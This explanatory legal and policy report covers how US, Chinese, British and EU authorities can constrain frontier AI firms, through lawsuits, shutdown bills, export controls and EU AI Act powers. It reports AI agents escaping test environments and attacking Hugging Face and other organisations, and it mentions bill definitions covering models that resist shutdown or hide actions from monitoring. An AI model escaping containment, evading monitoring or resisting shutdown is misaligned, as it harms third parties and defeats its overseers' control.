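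AT&T asked for records of the White House's contacts with the Justice Department about its merger. Judge Richard Leon refused because the company had not shown that the department had singled it out. Companies can seldom point to a similar merger that the department treated differently, since no two mergers are quite alike. Even good evidence of bias may not stop a court from blocking a merger that would harm competition. A company can separately claim that officials retaliated against it for its speech, and Anthropic won on such a claim in San Francisco.

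### Presidential control of the FTC

Until 2026, an FTC commissioner could in principle refuse a president's instructions and keep the job, because the president could legally remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes his stated reason, that her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

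The Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026), the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing commissioners violate the separation of powers. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld those limits.

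A court ruling now lets a president fire FTC commissioners who refuse to investigate a particular AI firm. The FTC still needs a court order to block a merger, so the ruling matters most for actions that don't begin in court, such as second requests and information orders. The president already had this kind of control over the Justice Department.

### How two states used charity law on OpenAI

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in that state.

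Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, started a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta investigated in California. Neither had to win a lawsuit. OpenAI's investors wanted the restructuring, and SoftBank could halve a planned funding round of up to $40 billion if the company did not finish by the end of 2025. OpenAI abandoned its first plan in May and accepted the states' conditions in October. Under California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's similar terms:

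- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or moving either headquarters out of the state.

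The attorneys general cannot order a halt themselves under these terms. If OpenAI ignored the committee, California could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the agreement. Bonta also made his consent depend on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave him, so he could try to reopen the deal if the company had misled him. But reversing the restructuring would be much harder now that investors have put in tens of billions of dollars more.

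The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In May a separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), asked Bonta to revisit the deal.

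The same method would not work on Anthropic, Google or Meta, because no charity controls them.

### What the state lawsuits could force OpenAI to do

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The state wants an injunction and wants Altman held personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states filed separately but shared lawyers, and that their complaints contained long identical passages.

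The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangering children. They want penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it shows they are aligned with human values. That demand is the broadest and looks hardest to win, since an Idaho judge would have to use a consumer protection law to control research in San Francisco. An order to change what ChatGPT tells children in Idaho is much more realistic.

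These suits can take years, but a company may settle before a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

#### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California's suit of 16 November concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July, about 700 of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

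Bonta had served a subpoena on 30 September. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The company did admit to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

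If California wins, OpenAI could have to repay money and give up profits, and each of the two defendants could have to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum for both defendants combined would be $400,000 if the court counts 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counts a million misled Californians.

An injunction could matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet, monitor its agents constantly, or stop certain experiments until it had done both. Because OpenAI develops its models in California, such an order could change how it builds products worldwide. Bonta could also request a preliminary injunction before any trial.

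OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has better comparisons to point to than AT&T had, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. But to use this as a defence, OpenAI would have to show that Bonta had an improper motive, and he can reply that OpenAI's incident was the most serious.

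## Passing a law aimed at one firm or at frontier models

The officials who sued OpenAI or sent Anthropic an export letter had to fit their demands to existing laws. Congress can pass a new law, and in April 2024 it passed one aimed at a single app, TikTok. In July 2026, members of the House proposed two broader bills, either of which would let officials suspend a frontier model.

### The TikTok law

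Trump first tried to end TikTok's Chinese ownership in 2020. Judges blocked his use of IEEPA, and ByteDance, the app's owner, never made the sale he ordered after a CFIUS review. Congress later passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024.

The Act names ByteDance and TikTok, so no official had to make a finding about either. Before the Act can apply to another company's app, the President must determine that a foreign adversary controls the company and that the company poses a significant threat to national security. He must also give public notice and report to Congress.

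Congress gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok. If it did not sell, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app, and hosting companies could no longer support it. A company that did so anyway faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it had served. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was about $850 billion. The same design would work against a frontier firm that rents its computing power, because Congress could penalize the cloud companies that supply it.

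The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if he certified to Congress that the parties had found a way to carry out the sale, made significant progress and signed binding agreements.

Any challenge had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where three appeals judges heard the case without a trial court first examining the evidence. They upheld the Act on 6 December 2024.

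#### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court ruled for the government in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. No justice dissented. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who owns an app.

A law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, because the Act singled out TikTok for its Chinese control and not for what its users said. Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

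The government had justified the Act by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data about Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw. Concern about manipulation is harder to separate from the content of speech, so the Court relied on data collection. It accepted that Chinese law could make ByteDance hand over data, gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about how China might use it, and concluded that Congress would have passed the Act for this reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the Act was neutral about content, but thought it would probably survive either test.

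The Court also limited its ruling. It wrote that a law targeting any other speaker would require "a distinct inquiry and separate considerations".

### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. On 20 January, his first day back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He renewed that instruction in April and June, and twice in September.

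Trump did not use the Act's extension, and could not have met its conditions in January because ByteDance had no binding agreement to sell. Instead, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they were not breaking the law by serving TikTok. She also said the Justice Department was giving up its claims against them, citing the President's powers over national security and foreign affairs.

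A president has wide discretion over whom to prosecute, and courts rarely order the government to bring a case. But Bondi's letters went well beyond that discretion. Congress had decided how long the President could delay and on what conditions, and the Constitution requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Under Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, as Trump did. But few people could have challenged him, because TikTok's users and suppliers benefited and a rival app would have struggled to prove how much business it had lost.

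#### The sale

On 25 September 2025 Trump approved a plan to move TikTok's American business into a joint venture. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15%. Other investors, including existing ByteDance shareholders, took 35.1%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% Chinese stake that would have left the venture under foreign-adversary control as the Act defines it.

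The venture has a seven-member board with an American majority. It stores American users' data with Oracle and retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on that data. But ByteDance owns the algorithm, licenses it to the venture, and has kept TikTok's advertising and online shopping business. The Act requires a sale to rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, so it is doubtful that this sale qualifies. The Act leaves that judgment to the President, who negotiated the deal.

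Congress had given ByteDance a choice between selling TikTok and having it banned. Trump withheld enforcement, which gave him a year to influence who bought TikTok and on what terms. He said the government would receive a "tremendous fee-plus" for arranging the deal, although the Act does not mention a fee.

A similar law against an AI firm would give a president the same opportunity. The firm's cloud suppliers would depend on official letters promising not to enforce the law, and the president could ask for something before renewing them. The suppliers could not fully rely on these letters. Under the TikTok law, the government has five years to sue over a violation, and a court might not let one attorney general give up claims on behalf of the next.

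### Whether Congress could single out an American AI firm

The TikTok law covers only companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by people based there, so it would not reach a frontier firm owned by Americans, Gulf funds and Asian chipmakers. Congress would need a new law, and it could not justify that law by citing a foreign owner's access to data.

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on why Congress passed the law. If Congress banned a model because it could break into computers, the government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous capability rather than an opinion. A court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny if Congress banned the model because the firm had refused the Pentagon's terms or because the model's answers leaned left, and the law would probably fail.

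#### Bills of attainder

The Constitution also forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only five times.

Naming a target is not enough to make a law a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that put Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes in government custody. It called Nixon "a legitimate class of one", because his materials needed urgent protection while earlier presidents' papers were already in libraries. To decide whether a law punishes, the Court asked:

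- whether the burden resembles a historical punishment, such as imprisonment, banishment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession;
- whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment;
- whether the record shows that Congress meant to punish.

Technology companies have lost under these tests. The defence act for fiscal 2018 banned federal agencies from using products of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit found that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian interference. Kaspersky had lost the federal government as a customer but could still sell to everyone else. Congress did not have to choose the narrowest measure or deal with every risky supplier at once.

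The next year's defence act went further against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei by also barring agencies from contracting with companies that relied on its equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. In *Huawei v. United States* (2020), a federal judge in Texas upheld the restrictions, reasoning that Huawei could still do business with other American customers. The judge also found that hostile remarks by individual members of Congress did not prove that Congress as a whole wanted to punish the company.

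Congress could pass a law modeled on the Huawei law to impose the boycott of Anthropic that Hegseth announced without any statute. Congress would still have to explain what danger the boycott addressed. Huawei's opponents could point to Chinese control, but the government has conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque model.

The electricity supplier Consolidated Edison won this kind of case in 2002. Two years earlier, New York had passed a law barring the company from charging customers for the cost of a nuclear plant's shutdown, and the law itself declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The Second Circuit held that the law was a bill of attainder. An AI firm would be in a similar position if Congress passed a law declaring that the firm had behaved badly and must bear the cost.

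A ban on all sales of one firm's models would be much easier to challenge in court than a ban on government purchases. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's attainder claim partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. A firm with no foreign owner would have no similar way to avoid a ban unless Congress let it return to the market after fixing a safety problem. The firm could also ask why Congress had not banned its competitors' models. It would use evidence like Anthropic's tests after the June controls, in which rival models produced the same exploit as Fable.

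### Two bills to suspend dangerous models

Congress can avoid most of the attainder problem by writing a rule for every model above a certain size. Two bipartisan House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 take this approach. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, two from each party.

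| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Models covered | Those that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
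| Trigger | A serious incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours, with an answer in five days | Within 10 days, with a hearing and an answer in 30 |
| Court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | The district court in Washington, but normally only after a final order |
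| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users or shut the system down, and to report an incident to Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown.

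An incident counts if a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also counts if the model resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. That last category is very broad, because chatbots misunderstand users every day and the bill sets no minimum level of harm for such a loss of control.

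In another way the bill is surprisingly narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only technology a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to that break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Homeland Security would also have to wait for an incident before acting, even if tests showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

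#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill would let the Commerce Department act before any harm occurs, and would cover development and internal use as well as sales. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

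The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and can skip the warning if the danger is too close. Suppose Commerce does this to Northgate, the invented AI firm:

- Day 0: Commerce serves the order, and Northgate takes its model offline.
- Day 10: Northgate asks for a hearing on the last day allowed.
- Day 40: Commerce has to decide by now. It must show Northgate the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
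- Day 44: Commerce issues a final order with written reasons. The provisional order would have lapsed the next day.
- Day 45: Northgate sues. The judge has 10 days to set a timetable.
- Day 134: The final order lapses unless Commerce makes a new finding.

Northgate would be without its model for more than six weeks before a judge could examine Commerce's reasons. Commerce could also let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, and Northgate would then never get ordinary court review. The June controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any court had power to intervene. However, the Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts.

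The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was retaliation for a firm's speech, which was Anthropic's most successful argument in San Francisco. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a firm might still get a hearing. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let a firm petition the D.C. Circuit on the first day.

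In return, the FRONTIER Act would give firms a protection that current law lacks. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and firms could sue if an official tried to do so any other way. This protection might have stopped the June letter, which one official defended as a way to protect government systems from attack. But Commerce could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as access by Chinese intelligence.

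The computing threshold may also cause trouble because the bill lets Commerce raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, Commerce could not use its emergency power against them. Homeland Security, by contrast, would have to update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year.

### Critics, and what happens in January

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists several AI safety groups that support the Kill Switch Act, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) said the bill would let the government shut AI down "on a whim". That overstates the power, since Homeland Security could act only in response to an incident, and its response would have to be proportionate. But the criticism has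 some force, because the definition of a loss of control is loose and there is no end date.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should limit state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already called the pre-emption in an earlier draft a "generational mistake". His group supports the Kill Switch Act. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that give people more protection than the federal law, but she had not released the new text by the end of the month.

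*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models during tests. Such rules would address the Hugging Face break-in more directly than a shutdown power would. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. The Energy Department would run the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

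At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it has not become law by 3 January 2027, it expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Democrats take control of the House that day, and Lieu becomes caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he also plans to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen. Trump could veto any of these bills, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. He may see little reason to sign the FRONTIER Act in particular, because it would replace powers he has already used with a power that expires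 and requires written findings.

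## What China, Britain and the European Union can do to their own AI firms

Most frontier firms outside the United States are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, and the EU's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. China has used its powers over technology companies more harshly than Britain or the EU, and the companies it targeted have almost never challenged it in court. Britain can give a company an order that the company is forbidden to disclose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a model's weights for testing and take the model off the market.

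### China's hold over its AI companies

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Officers do not need a court order to ask for help, and anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or longer if the obstruction is a crime. The government points out that the law also requires officers to respect people's rights. But the law does not define the help officers can ask for, so that help could include handing over a copy of a model's weights. There is no publicly known case of officials using the law that way.

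Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company normally has to register the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. It can block a release by not answering the application. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they would not stop a lab from training a dangerous model.

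The Chinese state also buys small stakes that come with a seat on the board. In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such stakes give the state influence mainly through a director who hears about plans early and can object, whereas the US government's golden share in US Steel carries a list of vetoes.

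Since August 2020, Chinese companies have needed a licence to export certain AI technology, including algorithms that recommend content to users. The government added these algorithms to its control list while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in who could acquire TikTok's algorithm.

#### Ant and Alibaba

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was preparing to raise about $34 billion in the largest stock market listing ever. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

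The exchange cited changes in financial regulation. Regulators had some reason for concern, because Ant arranged a huge volume of loans and kept little of the risk. But officials had approved the listing only days before Ma's speech.

China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) 107 days later, on 10 April 2021. The American search case against Google took nearly four years to reach a ruling on liability. Alibaba could legally have challenged the fine in court but publicly accepted it. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and even if Alibaba had won, it would still have needed the same government's approval for much of its business.

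Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value in the two years after Ma's speech, though pandemic lockdowns and a weak economy contributed. The government later wanted the company's help. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, to a meeting of business leaders. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

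#### Travel limits and the Manus deal

Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The press also reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The government published no such rule, so it is unclear how many people these limits affect.

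The travel limits in the Manus case are better documented. Manus makes AI agents that run largely on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier firm. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it was buying Manus for $2 billion. Chinese officials began a review in January. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported that they had barred the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China since March.

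On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Its one-line notice gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). The law firm O’Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, which suggests that officials wanted to disregard the company's Singapore registration. Security review decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law, so Manus had no obvious way to challenge the order.

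Meta had already started putting Manus technology into its products. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Manus was operating independently again under its original founders by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

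China kept the technology from an American company, but other founders now know that moving abroad may not let them sell to a foreign buyer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders and says the planning agency promised in April to examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely. Investors who are unsure they can sell their shares will pay less for them or back founders who start their companies elsewhere.

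### Secret notices in Britain

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Home Secretary give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help investigators who have a warrant. The notice can also require the company to remove encryption it has applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve it. The notice can apply to companies and conduct outside Britain.

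Before issuing a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users affected. The company may not reveal the notice's existence without permission. If the company refuses to comply, the minister can ask a court for an injunction. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds new requirements.

A company can also ask the minister to review a notice. The review can take 180 days, and the company does not have to comply in the meantime, but it may not change its service in ways that would reduce its ability to help. A British notice is therefore much slower than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in an evening.

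Britain's notices regime probably covers chatbot companies. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) calls the legal definitions "intentionally broad" and applies them to messaging and cloud services. If an AI firm encrypted its users' conversations so that it could not read them, a notice could require it to maintain a way to read them. But a notice has to support surveillance powers, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a model's weights or delaying a launch.

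A national security notice is less well known and could matter more to an AI lab. With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, the minister can use one to make a telecommunications operator in Britain take steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services to an intelligence agency. The minister cannot use a notice if its main purpose is to do something that requires a warrant. A lab that counts as an operator could receive a secret order to help GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, use its model. The lab could argue that Parliament was thinking of telephone networks, but it would have to do so largely in secret.

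#### The Apple case

Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the main test of technical capability notices. It concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they store. Apple received a notice in January 2025. After newspapers revealed it the next month, Apple withdrew the setting from British users. Court documents later showed that the notice covered iCloud customers worldwide, as Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports.

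After American officials objected, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. Britain then issued a new notice limited to British users. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that Apple had gone back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases.

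On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a technical capability notice, rejecting the UK government's argument that even confirming the notice would harm national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges inferred that the government had authorised earlier press briefings, so official confirmation would tell its enemies little. The judges agreed to keep the notice's contents secret.

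The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) expects a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice. Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate companies' security features at all. If Apple wins on that point, Britain will find it harder to control how AI firms protect their users' data. The government could avoid a ruling by withdrawing the notice or settling.

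Apple's bargaining position came as much from American officials' support as from the tribunal proceedings. A British AI start-up that received the same notice could not expect that support and could not lawfully disclose the notice to the press.

#### Patents and a promised AI law

Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department can use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent, or authorise a contractor to do so. It does not need to show an emergency. The owner gets compensation, which a court sets if the two sides cannot agree. In 1965 the House of Lords held that an earlier version of this power covered antibiotics patented by Pfizer, which the health ministry had imported for hospitals. Crown use, like the American patent power, does not give the government trade secrets or model weights.

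Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It has not introduced a bill, so ministers have no general power to order a model off the market for being dangerous.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission direct control over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that a company reduce the model's risks, restrict its sale or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks.

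*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights for an evaluation, along with every kind of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. No US statute clearly goes that far. But the access is only for evaluation and doesn't give the Commission a right to keep the model and use it.

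In an urgent case, the Commission can order a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on initial evidence, that the company has broken the Act. Before it can impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

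A company could challenge the urgent power itself by arguing that legislators never granted it to the Commission. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about evaluations and the procedure for fines, and the AI Act's article on market restrictions does not mention emergency orders. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request a restriction and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. EU courts have not yet ruled on this.

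#### The first investigations

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests in October 2026, after their agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

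The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission might answer that a company must assess the risks of a model it plans to sell, and that losing control of the model in a test shows it assessed them badly. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU will have much weaker powers before a model's release.

Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

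#### What this means for Mistral

Mistral has to follow the same rules as its American competitors. It has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and Christoph notes that signatories can expect fewer information requests.

The maximum fine can be a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. For a company with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of its turnover. For a company with €300 million in turnover, it would be 5%. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the 3% maximum would be more than €9 billion.

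A recall would achieve less against Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, because the Commission could stop only further distribution.

Mistral could ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to cancel an order. Suing does not suspend the order, so Mistral would have to ask a judge separately to suspend it. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

#### The powers that stay national

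The Commission cannot use the AI Act to make Mistral work for an army or an intelligence agency. The Act leaves national security to member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Mistral sold a model to both the public and the French army, the Act would still apply to the model's civilian use. The line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw, according to Verfassungsblog, a legal blog.

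France has a much stronger power of its own. Since 2023, its Defence Code has let the government requisition people, companies, goods and services when a present or foreseeable threat endangers activities essential to the life of the nation. The cabinet orders the requisition by decree, and the state pays compensation. Because the power covers services, it is easier to apply to an AI model than the American seizure statutes, which mostly concern plants and goods. Mistral could challenge a requisition by asking France's highest administrative court for an emergency ruling, which can come within 48 hours if a fundamental freedom is at stake.

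Member states also screen foreign investment and decide on export licences under common EU rules.

### How the three compare with the United States

| | Speed | Secrecy | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ten days from Ma's speech to the suspension of Ant's listing | The Manus order gave no reasons | Very limited in practice. Foreign-investment security decisions are final |
| Britain | Consultation and a judge's approval come first, and a review can take 180 days | The company may not disclose the notice | A specialist tribunal, partly in closed session |
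| European Union | An urgent order has no fixed waiting period, but the Commission has yet to use one | Business secrets stay confidential | The EU courts, with full power to change a fine |
| United States | The June export letter took effect the same evening | Commerce does not publish its letters, but Anthropic could announce the one it received | Strong against most agency orders, weak against export controls |

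The United States can act against its AI firms at closer to China's speed than its legal system would suggest. The Commerce Department did not need a judge's approval to take Fable off the market, and Anthropic chose to negotiate, as Alibaba had chosen to accept its fine. But no large Chinese technology company has won a public dispute with the Chinese government like Anthropic's San Francisco case against the Pentagon.

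These cases are not close equivalents. Ant and Alibaba got into trouble over finance and online shopping, before chatbots became important, and Apple's case concerns its customers' data. The EU's first targets are American, so it is unclear whether the Commission would be as strict with Mistral, which many European politicians want to succeed.

The public record is also fuller for some countries than for others. Anthropic's lawsuits made the Pentagon's internal memorandum public, while Chinese companies rarely describe the pressure they are under. In Britain, an AI firm may already have received a secret notice that it is legally barred from mentioning.

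## Challenging a government order in court

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but negotiated over Commerce's export controls. A firm that receives such an order has to decide within days whether to obey it, where to sue and on what grounds, often before seeing the government's evidence.

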